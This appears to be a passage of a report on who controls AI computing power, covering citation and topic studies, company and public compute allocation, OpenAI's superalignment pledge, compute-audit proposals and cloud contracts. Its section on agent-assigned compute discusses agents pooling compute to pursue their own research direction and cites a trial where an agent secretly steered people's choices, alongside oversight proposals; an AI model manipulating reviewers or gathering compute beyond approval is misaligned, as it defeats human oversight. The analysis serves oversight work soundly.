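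University researchers thus lost most of their role in building the largest models but kept a large role in studying them. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories. One of their examples is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which two Google DeepMind researchers shared with a university scientist. They are right about the most expensive models, but paper counts do not show the same shift. They also advise universities to stop competing at the frontier and concentrate on checking and curating what others produce. If universities follow this advice, their research topics will change partly by choice, and their papers alone will not show how much of the change was due to a shortage of chips.

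### Which papers others cite

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether projects with more computing power have more influence. They studied 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 at three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For papers that reported their GPUs, they multiplied the number of chips by each chip's peak 16-bit speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which equals the peak speed of four Nvidia A100s or about one and a quarter H100s.

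Citations were spread far more evenly than hardware. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capable hardware had 84 to 90 percent of all reported capability but received 27 to 32 percent of the citations. If hardware and citations were unrelated, that fifth would have received about 20 percent. Some of the contrast comes from the wide range of GPU counts, since one paper with 512 GPUs has more than a hundred papers with four GPUs each combined.

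Chen and colleagues then ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year and topic, adjusting for the conference and the number of authors and institutions. A tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points (95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). Hardware accounted for only an additional 0.4 percent of the variation in rank. With a different citation ranking, the rise was 1.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

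Hao and colleagues also found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, though some highly cited papers came from institutions with modest computing power. They compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only conference in their study that makes its rejections public. Rejected papers had used somewhat fewer GPUs on average, but the distributions were very similar. There is therefore little evidence for their broader claim that more GPUs went with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences.

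Company funding seems to be associated with a larger citation advantage than extra hardware is. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorts 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their acknowledged funding. It reports that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of papers with only public or charitable funding and 2 percent of papers with none. These percentages match the last column of the table, which divides each group's h5-index by its number of papers.

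| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or charitable only | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper would therefore have needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, and a publicly funded one 893. Dividing the index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose that in two equally successful groups, the share of papers with at least c citations is 20 ÷ c. A group of N papers then has an index of:

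h = √(20 × N)

The index is 316 for 5,000 papers, or 6.3 percent of the papers, and 707 for 25,000 papers, or 2.8 percent. The smaller group looks more than twice as successful only because it has fewer papers.

Medians avoid this problem, and the median company-funded paper still had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. The gap may be due to popular subjects, well-known authors or useful software. For example, many researchers cite the PyTorch paper because they use the software, which Meta developed for building AI models. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and take it to mean that funding explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives 1.8 percent.

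They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind more in their citations. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average for all types of funding. Their references were also slightly more recent, by about three months compared with those of unfunded papers.

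A shortage of chips could change what researchers study even if hardware is only weakly linked to citations. Groups with few chips might give up on training models, study small or free ones instead, and do it well enough to be cited as often as better-equipped groups. Chen and colleagues compare each paper only with others on the same topic, which makes sense for measuring influence but would miss any effect of hardware on the choice of topic.

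### Which topics researchers choose

Klinger and colleagues, who first released their study in 2020, measured topics directly. They collected AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, up to August 2020. A program sorted the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, based on which words tended to appear together. They then calculated diversity in three main ways. One applies measures of evenness such as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, with topics in place of companies. Another, the Rao–Stirling index, also considers how different the topics are:

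diversity = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics

Here p is a topic's share of the research and d is the distance between two topics, which is small if they often occur in the same papers. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. A field that divides its work equally between two unrelated topics, with a distance of 1, scores 0.5. If the topics are closely related, with a distance of 0.2, the field scores 0.1. The last measure adds up the distances between topics regardless of each topic's share of the research.

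Evenness and the Rao–Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, as researchers applied neural networks to many new problems, and were flat from 2017. Klinger and colleagues call this broadly consistent with a narrowing, but only some of their calculations show a decline, so "stopped broadening" would describe most of them more accurately. The field was also growing very fast, and 60 percent of the AI papers they found appeared after 2018. A topic that keeps a 1 percent share of a field that triples in size has three times as many papers.

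Their data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of about 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 and 35 percent in 2024. This suggests that researchers are converging on one kind of tool, but they use it to study subjects as different as translation and computer security.

In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and ways to run neural networks on GPUs. They did relatively little on health, ethics and law, or on methods other than neural networks. A comparison of 188 organisations gave weaker results. Companies again tended to be less diverse, but for evenness and the Rao–Stirling index, only three of the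 twelve estimates were more than twice their standard errors.

Company ownership may not be the reason for the difference. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although these rankings are very uncertain. Such universities probably have more computing than most, and they work closely with companies. Access to chips could have narrowed their research, but so could company funding or a wish to work on the most prestigious topics. Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive. To learn about causes, they suggest tracking how researchers' topics change after the researchers move to a company, or how a university's topics change as it collaborates with one.

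The later study by Gnewuch and Ruas shows only a small difference in the breadth of citations. Ten fields received 77 percent of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75 percent in publicly funded papers and 72 percent in unfunded ones.

Comparisons of hardware by topic are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found the most capable equipment in papers on language modelling, code and AI agents, and less capable equipment in papers on syntax and sentiment analysis. Researchers may choose syntax because they have few GPUs, or syntax research may need few GPUs. Hao and colleagues found similar GPU use across most subjects and methods, with pre-training as the only significant exception. This could mean that hardware has little effect on the choice of topic, or that tight budgets limit projects on every subject. If most groups have between one and eight GPUs, published projects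 will use that many whatever their subject, and projects that need 800 will not appear in the comparison.

Releasing a model is a more visible way to steer research. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. In 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, 65 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied or experimented with BERT and its relatives. That was about 3 percent of the conference's papers and more than three times as many as in 2019. Training even a medium-sized version of BERT could cost more than an academic project could afford, so Google's release made this research possible for many groups. Meta's open-weight Llama models later became the most used in the papers that Hao and colleagues collected.

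A company that gives a model away provides university groups with more to study, but it also decides which model they study. Whether this narrows research as a whole depends on what these groups would have done otherwise. In *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, Liang and Yu examine why papers cite one another, along with topic shifts and resource gaps. The reasons for citations can help identify dependence on a company's model, because a group that builds its experiments on BERT relies on Google's release far more than one that mentions BERT in passing.

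### What published papers leave out

Most papers on foundation models do not report how many GPUs the researchers used. Hao and colleagues found a number in only about 16.5 percent of their papers, so their median of four GPUs is based on that minority. Chen and colleagues could calculate capability for 38.5 percent of their papers. Some of the data was missing because the software that read the papers overlooked it. In 312 papers whose authors took part in a survey, the software found the number of GPUs in 116 and human readers found it in 172. The authors could supply it for 288.

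The survey of 229 researchers also suggests that papers understate the hardware used. In the 140 cases where both the paper and the survey gave a GPU count, 46 percent of authors said they had used more GPUs than their paper reported, and 15 percent said fewer. Some had left experiments out of the final version or reported only the equipment for their main experiments.

Researchers who use a company's model over the internet may have no GPUs to report, so the comparison can leave out their project even if it uses a lot of computing in the company's data centre. A count of GPUs also cannot measure the project's dependence on the company's prices and on continued access to the model. Chen and colleagues expect these gaps to distort recent trends more than their citation results, which cover papers only up to 2023.

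Better-equipped groups usually also have more money, more experienced researchers and better-known names. Chen and colleagues tried to control for this in 2,077 papers by including the authors' earlier citations, publishing experience and the standing of their institutions in the analysis. With these controls, the advantage from ten times the capability fell from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points. The small drop suggests that reputation does not explain the whole advantage, but past citations are a poor measure of talent, especially for young researchers.

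Companies also keep much of their research to themselves. The share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving to technical reports on their own websites. Klinger and colleagues expected unpublished company work to be mostly applied, and thought that including it would have made company research look even narrower. But a company might also hide its most unusual ideas because they are valuable. Using only 94 papers, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that 81 percent of purely academic teams released their code, and that teams with only company authors were about 32 percentage points less likely to do so.

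Research papers don't show which questions went unstudied because nobody had the computing power to pursue them. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) warns that a few players increasingly set the direction of discovery. It draws on more than five million AI-related papers and searches their acknowledgements for words such as "supercomputer". This can identify groups that used a supercomputer and thanked its operator, but not groups that applied for access and were refused, or that never applied.

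Hao and colleagues' survey has a similar gap, because it was open only to people with a finished, publicly available paper. Researchers who had abandoned a project for lack of chips could report it only if they had finished a different one. A better survey would start from a list of everyone working in a field and ask which projects they had dropped in the past year, and why. It would also ask how much effort it took to get computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) treats the time researchers spend competing for and administering funding as part of the cost of research. A small college with no staff to help with applications may get no computing time, even where a programme would have accepted it.

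### Grants, cut-offs and lotteries

A fair test of whether computing access steers topics would compare similar researchers whose access changed for some outside reason, and few studies come close to doing this. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) describes a Clemson University study of 212 institutions, some of which had one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Institutions with such a machine produced more papers and doctorates relative to the size of their faculty and the test scores of incoming graduate students. The difference was nearly twofold in chemistry but only about 9 percent in physics. Universities that can buy a supercomputer can also buy many other things, which could explain some of the difference, and the study measured the amount of research, not its topics.

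*Powering Innovation* improves on this with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at universities that gained access) − (change at other universities)

Subtracting the change at universities without the computers removes permanent differences between universities and any trend they share. The study found that access to high-performance computing made universities more efficient at innovation, partly by widening the scope of their research. But it also helped them attract leading researchers, who may have brought the new topics with them. The comparison is fair only if both groups of universities would have changed in the same way without the computers.

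*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) addresses steering more directly, because it studies the direction of research as well as its amount. It isolates the effect of limited computing by using features of the allocation process at XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers time on supercomputers around the country. The applicants came from many sciences, so the results may not apply to AI researchers. They had also already chosen projects that might win time, so the study cannot measure any steering that happened before they applied.

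American export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, cut off computing on a much larger scale. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers turned to models and software that need less computing. DeepSeek, for example, built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. This suggests that scarcity can push research towards efficiency and perhaps add topics that well-supplied laboratories neglect. But developers everywhere want cheaper models, so China's turn to efficiency should be compared with the change elsewhere over the same years. The controls also affected trade, national policy and investment, which may have influenced research too.

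Programmes that score applications offer a cleaner comparison. In 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the country's shared research computers, gave time on ordinary processors only to applications that scored at least 2.1 out of 5. Applicants who scored 2.0 and 2.2 probably differ very little, so a sharp difference in their later work would be good evidence that access had an effect. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. The Canadian case is a poor test because few applicants were near the cut-off, given an average score of 3.9, and those below it could still use spare capacity. A cut-off for scarce AI chips, set closer to the average score, would be a better test.

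A lottery would be better still, and some research funders already use one to award grants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and others have set a minimum quality and drawn at random among the proposals that meet it. A clearly weaker proposal can then beat a stronger one. A computing programme could address this by funding its best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those that reviewers could not tell apart in quality.

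A test for steering would require every applicant to submit two plans before the draw, one for a large allocation and one for the equipment they already had. Independent readers who did not know the draw's result would later compare both plans with each group's actual work, including abandoned projects as well as papers. The investigators would keep all the winners in the analysis, even those that barely used their chips, because dropping them would bring back the differences in skill and motivation that the draw had removed.

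The number of groups needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual 5 percent significance test and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it is roughly:

groups on each side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

Here p is the average of the two rates. If 30 percent of losing groups changed their topic anyway and 45 percent of winners did, a study would need about 165 groups on each side to detect the difference. If only 35 percent of winners changed topic, it would need almost 1,400 on each side, which is more than most programmes could recruit. The effect would be harder to detect if some losers found chips elsewhere or used a winner's chips.

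Even a perfect lottery of this kind would measure only the effect of having more computing, and who owns the computers might have a separate effect. To test this, a programme could randomly assign some winners time on a public computer and others the same amount on one company's cloud. If researchers on the company's cloud moved towards its models and tools while those on the public computer did not, then the supplier, and not just the amount of computing, would be steering them.

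## How companies and public programmes divide their computing

How an organisation divides its compute is the most direct evidence of its priorities, because it reflects failed experiments, secret work and service to customers, while research papers cover only finished projects. Companies disclose only fragments of this information. Public programmes usually explain how they choose among applicants, but they have far fewer chips to allocate.

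### Research, products and customers

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. In 2025 the two uses were roughly equal, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. A list of the models OpenAI released would therefore leave out most of what its researchers did with the chips.

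OpenAI's research compute grew in 2025 even though its share of the total fell. If the 2024 spending shares also applied to the chips in use at the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 275,000 H100e for research. A half share of its fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 870,000 H100e. On these rough figures, research compute tripled while inference compute grew about eightfold.

The even split for 2025 also leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips might add 25 percent to OpenAI's total. All of this extra computing is inference, so counting it would raise inference's share of the total from 50 to 60 percent.

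A growing share for inference doesn't necessarily mean that managers care less about research. Customers decide how much they use a product, and their payments help to pay for experiments. Better AI may also pull chips back towards research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the compute for research and development:

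software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI agents triple the labour and the compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If the company triples both, progress speeds up by a factor of 3. Tadepalli concludes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Better tools could therefore shift computing towards research even if the company's owners and aims stay the same.

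Google's cloud business gets about half of the company's machine-learning compute. It provides part of this to outside customers and uses part to run Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google divides the other half between Google DeepMind and other internal uses, such as recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or advertisements a person sees.

Meta split its compute about evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025, according to outside estimates that Epoch AI cites. It therefore used about half of one of the world's largest computing fleets mainly to choose content and advertisements. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, promised its new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI considers it plausible that frontier AI's share has since grown. Zuckerberg has the voting power to insist on such a change, which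 fits Cohen's account of founder control. But companies without a controlling founder also increased their spending on AI, so competition might have produced the same shift.

A company that keeps chips for its own research gives up the rent it could charge for them. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI's researchers could have used those chips, but the company evidently valued their work at less than its competitor would pay. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and such increases make it more expensive to reserve chips for research that has no paying customer.

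### OpenAI's pledge to superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team for "superalignment", research on how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this effort over the next four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune magazine then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

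Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after a group of US senators asked about the pledge, the company said it was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over several years. It said the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the company did not say in its reply how much compute safety work had used.

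The different wordings allow for very different amounts:

- Twenty percent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 would be about 20,000 H100e.
- If the pledge meant one year's use of those chips, spread over four years, it would average about 5,000.
- Twenty percent of all computing resources, as OpenAI put it in 2024, would have been about 350,000 by the end of 2025.

The first two figures would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, because the original promise fixed an amount of computing while the fleet was growing fourfold a year, a company could keep it in full and still be giving only about 1 percent of its fleet to safety two and a half years later.

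The refused requests show who decides more clearly than the percentages do. Two groups inside the company disagreed about chips, and the group that controlled the chips prevailed, despite a public promise to the other group. Most of the people who described this spoke anonymously, but Leike gave his name.

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is more specific than OpenAI's pledge because it describes compute already used and names the period. But it covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety work.

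The 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent are shares of different totals. If Anthropic devotes half its compute to research and development, as OpenAI did in 2025, 6 percent of that half would be about 36,000 H100e, based on Anthropic's fleet in December 2025. That is nearly twice the 20,000 H100e implied by the first reading of OpenAI's pledge, though only 3 percent of Anthropic's total compute.

### Who decides and what outsiders can check

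Several people decide in turn how to divide a developer's chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's process in a 2025 interview. Altman and the head of the products division decided how to split the chips between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects, and a small team moved chips between groups as work finished. At Google and Meta, executives of the parent company must first divide chips between the AI laboratory and the rest of the business.

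A handful of senior people make the largest decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, lists chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policies, and safety committees. None of them answers to the public for how compute is divided the way an official answers for a public budget.

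Outsiders can check the amount of compute far more easily than its purpose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 6 percent figure, Anthropic proposed that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of totals, since outsiders can see buildings in satellite images and use power contracts and bills to estimate the maximum number of chips running. But a cluster draws about the same power whether its users are testing a model for dangerous behaviour or training it to sell advertisements.

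A recent inspection shows how much outside checks depend on the company's consent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the plan had also included a check of how much compute went to safety, but this was dropped partway through. The 6 percent figure therefore lacks the outside check that would have been most useful. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and that they will monitor measures like this one.

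Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out in more detail how such monitoring could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and other research. It also estimates how much compute stood idle.
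3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category.
4. An outside auditor checks the logs and the published figures.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has legal consequences, such as in financial reports. They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, for example by running research on chips outside the log or labelling capabilities research as something else. They think further safeguards could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audits would be accurate enough to enforce a rule that cut capabilities research from two-thirds of the total to a fifth, but not to confirm Anthropic's figure for safety, which is smaller than the error.

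Computing jobs may be harder to classify as safety or capabilities work than to count. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest workable rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it because companies would then have no reason to use their remaining compute for safety, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and information. Their own rule counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, which makes sense for slowing AI development but would understate safety research in a study of priorities. The same logs could therefore yield quite different but defensible figures for safety, depending on what the figures are for.

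### Compute that AI agents assign

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now also start jobs on company clusters. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. It classified 26 percent of its AI research and development work that month as led by AI, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means an agent completes most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Anthropic said AI was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

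How much compute these agents control is less clear. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in the same week of July, but press accounts differ on what the 12 percent is a share of. Also, when an agent runs an experiment its supervisor chose, it uses chips without deciding how to allocate them.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much compute agents can assign to experiments without human approval. They contrast two agents. One is told to make a program run faster and can decide only how. The other can design new kinds of model and test them on a large share of the company's chips, so it could influence what the next generation of AI is like. Both might work with equal independence, but only the second has the resources to pursue its own research direction, so they would measure an agent's independence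 and resources separately.

They would also count agents that can coordinate as a group. If each of 30,000 agents could use eight H100e without asking, no single agent would control more than an ordinary academic project does, but together they could assign 240,000 H100e, a fifth of the computing Anthropic was using in December 2025. A limit on each agent would do little unless the company also limited the total.

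The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help here, because they would record which agent started each research job and which jobs or agents that job started in turn. An auditor could then trace a chain of jobs back to the last person who approved something. But approval may mean little if people agree to whatever an agent suggests. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, when an AI agent secretly promoted an option, people chose it 86 percent of the time. To test whether staff are really reviewing agents' requests, Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the staff reject.

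Pistillo and colleagues interpret the public evidence as showing that people at AI companies still set the general research directions and make the largest decisions. If that changes, it would be even harder to tell from a cluster's ownership whose priorities it serves. The owner could still switch off the chips, but would find it hard to explain why the cluster had run one experiment and not another.

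### Four public programmes

Governments also own AI computers and share them out by published rules. The table compares four programmes. Most of their chips are Nvidia GH200s, which have the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so each counts as one H100e.

| Programme | Main computing | Who allocates it | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), pilot | Shares of existing machines, such as DeltaAI and Vista (about 600 H100e each), and company credits | The National Science Foundation and partner agencies | A project that fits the call's theme and needs the equipment |
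| EuroHPC AI factories | Several national machines; the largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100e | EuroHPC for the EU's share, the host countries for the rest | Scientific merit for research; mainly eligibility and readiness for small business requests |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | About 6,000 H100e, nearly all in Isambard-AI in Bristol | The government and its research funding body, UKRI | Scientific merit, or fit with a government priority |
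| Switzerland's Alps | About 10,800 H100e, shared with other sciences | The national supercomputing centre and, for its AI programme, two federal universities | Scientific merit and a plan for using the machine |

NAIRR differs from a company's fleet mainly in that it began without a large machine of its own. The pilot opened in January 2024 and combined time on computers at universities and national laboratories with donations from companies. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and support, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Officials and reviewers choose the projects, but some of the chips still belong to a hyperscaler. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) criticises Congress for neither fully authorising nor fully funding the programme. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, about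 what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every nineteen days in 2026.

The gap is just as wide in chips. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100e, was 320 times the size of Isambard-AI and more than 70 times the size of JUPITER. If Anthropic's safety research used around 36,000 H100e, that research alone had about 50% more than the largest public machine in the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public machines, because about half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers and physicists and climate scientists need 64-bit arithmetic, which H100e does not measure. The half of OpenAI's fleet used for research was still 36 times the size of JUPITER.

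Demand is harder to measure than supply because applicants ask for what they think they can get. The EuroHPC AI factories offer companies three sizes of award, and the middle one allows up to 50,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run about 70 chips for a month, which is plenty for adapting an existing model. OpenAI's whole fleet would use that many GPU-hours in under two minutes. A start-up that wanted to train a large model from scratch would probably never apply for the middle award, so applications for it would not measure how much computing such companies lack.

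Britain's plans are a better sign that supply falls short. In January 2025 the government said it would expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. A twentyfold expansion would take it from 6,000 H100e to 120,000, about a tenth of what Anthropic was using in December 2025.

The projects that receive computing time are varied. NAIRR's first call asked for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its first 35 projects included work on the safety of language models and on privacy, but also on mapping damaged permafrost from satellite images, identifying farm pests and building a model for studying lakes and oceans. In Britain, University College London, Bangor University and Nvidia used Isambard-AI to train a model that can reason in Welsh. Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, an open model. Its training text covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent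 of the text is not in English.

### Whether public allocation widens the agenda

Taufer and colleagues argue that companies will put most of their resources into problems that matter to them, and that nobody may notice which ideas are neglected as a result. A government can support work that is hard to sell. They give the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The US National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto's work on it decades before it became central to the AI industry, and Barto shared the Turing Award announced in 2025.

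That example is about grants rather than computing time, and it was chosen with hindsight because it succeeded. The paper comes from the Computing Research Association, whose members would receive much of the requested funding. But the projects on public machines lend some support to its argument. Klinger and colleagues found that companies have done relatively little work on health, ethics and law. Few companies would expect to profit from permafrost maps or a Welsh model.

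Public programmes seem to have widened the subjects of research more than its methods. Apertus is a Transformer, like most commercial language models. Researchers made the Welsh model by further training one of Nvidia's open models. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps all use the same Nvidia chip, so a method that runs badly on Nvidia hardware runs badly on all three. This is consistent with the theories set out earlier, in which the holder of control rights chooses the subject and the equipment favours certain methods.

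Officials and reviewers also have preferences that can narrow research. The British government promised its own AI safety institute priority on the new machines. NAIRR's first call favoured trustworthy AI because the government of the day did, and a later government can choose another theme. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals assigned to them at random. The reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. Reviewers of computing time often want evidence that a program already runs well on the machine, which further disadvantages untried methods.

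Public allocation is not necessarily narrower than a company's, because each will probably miss some work the other would support. A panel can back work that leads to no product, whereas an executive usually wants one, but the executive can back a strange idea without having to persuade a wary panel. The number of separate decision-makers may therefore matter more than whether they are public or private. One national programme with one panel could be narrower than five competing companies. EuroHPC has more than one decision-maker, so an applicant who fails at the European level can still apply to a host country.

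Researchers have studied shared resources like this for decades. In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while the damage to the pasture falls on everyone. Elinor Ostrom replied that real communities had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without private owners or orders from the state. She found that the lasting systems shared several features, including clear rules about who could use the resource, a say for most users in changing the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and mild penalties that grew with repeated offences.

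*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI and counts NAIRR and EuroHPC among the examples of pooled computing. Both fit the principles in defining who may apply. But by Ostrom's standard they are public services rather than commons, because officials write the rules. A researcher who thinks the criteria are wrong can complain or apply elsewhere but has no vote on changing them.

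BigScience, another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, comes closer. More than a thousand volunteers from many countries organised themselves into working groups and in 2022 released BLOOM, an open model covering 46 natural languages. They chose the languages, data and licence together, but not the size of the machine. The French government had granted them time on its Jean Zay supercomputer, where the final training run used 384 Nvidia A100 chips (about 120 H100e) for three and a half months. Users can therefore govern a project together while someone else decides how much compute it gets.

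Giving users control over the compute as well could lead them to keep newcomers out, because every chip-hour that a newcomer uses is one that existing members lose. The clear boundaries that Ostrom describes help a commons to last, but they could also protect the research interests of whoever joined first. A shared machine would probably need to reserve some time for outsiders, and perhaps let people other than its members award that time.

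However open a public programme is, its computing capacity limits how much of the research agenda it can change. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps together have about 40,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. That is enough for hundreds of academic projects that no company would have supported, but too little to try a radically different kind of model at the scale companies use. If ownership of computing has narrowed the field's methods as well as its subjects, public allocation would need to support experiments at that scale to widen the range of methods.

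## Contracts, cut-offs and government orders

Public programmes publish their rules for allocating computing, but the terms between a cloud company and an AI developer are normally secret. In recent years, outsiders have learned them when a regulator demanded the documents, when one of the companies prepared to sell shares to the public, and when a dispute reached a court. Governments have also used their powers over chips and over the models that run on them.

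### Terms between cloud companies and developers

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to supply documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

Much of the money the cloud companies invested came back to them. Amazon had announced investments of $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google had agreed to invest $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. The FTC's staff thought investors might have wanted these promises as a way to limit their losses. One cloud company noted internally that it could sell the capacity to someone else or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

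The developers received discounted computing and gave up some choices about their products. At least one could not release a model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud, or directly sell models substantially better than those it offered there. At least one cloud company was entitled to advance notice of its partner's important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff's list of key terms does not include a right for cloud companies to choose a developer's research projects. The contracts therefore shifted control over model sales more clearly than control over research.

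The cloud companies also learned a lot about businesses they compete with. One could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. An internal document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for AI's future computing needs. When Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might gain insight into its business, a cloud company had already gained such insight into its partner's business in at least one of the three partnerships.

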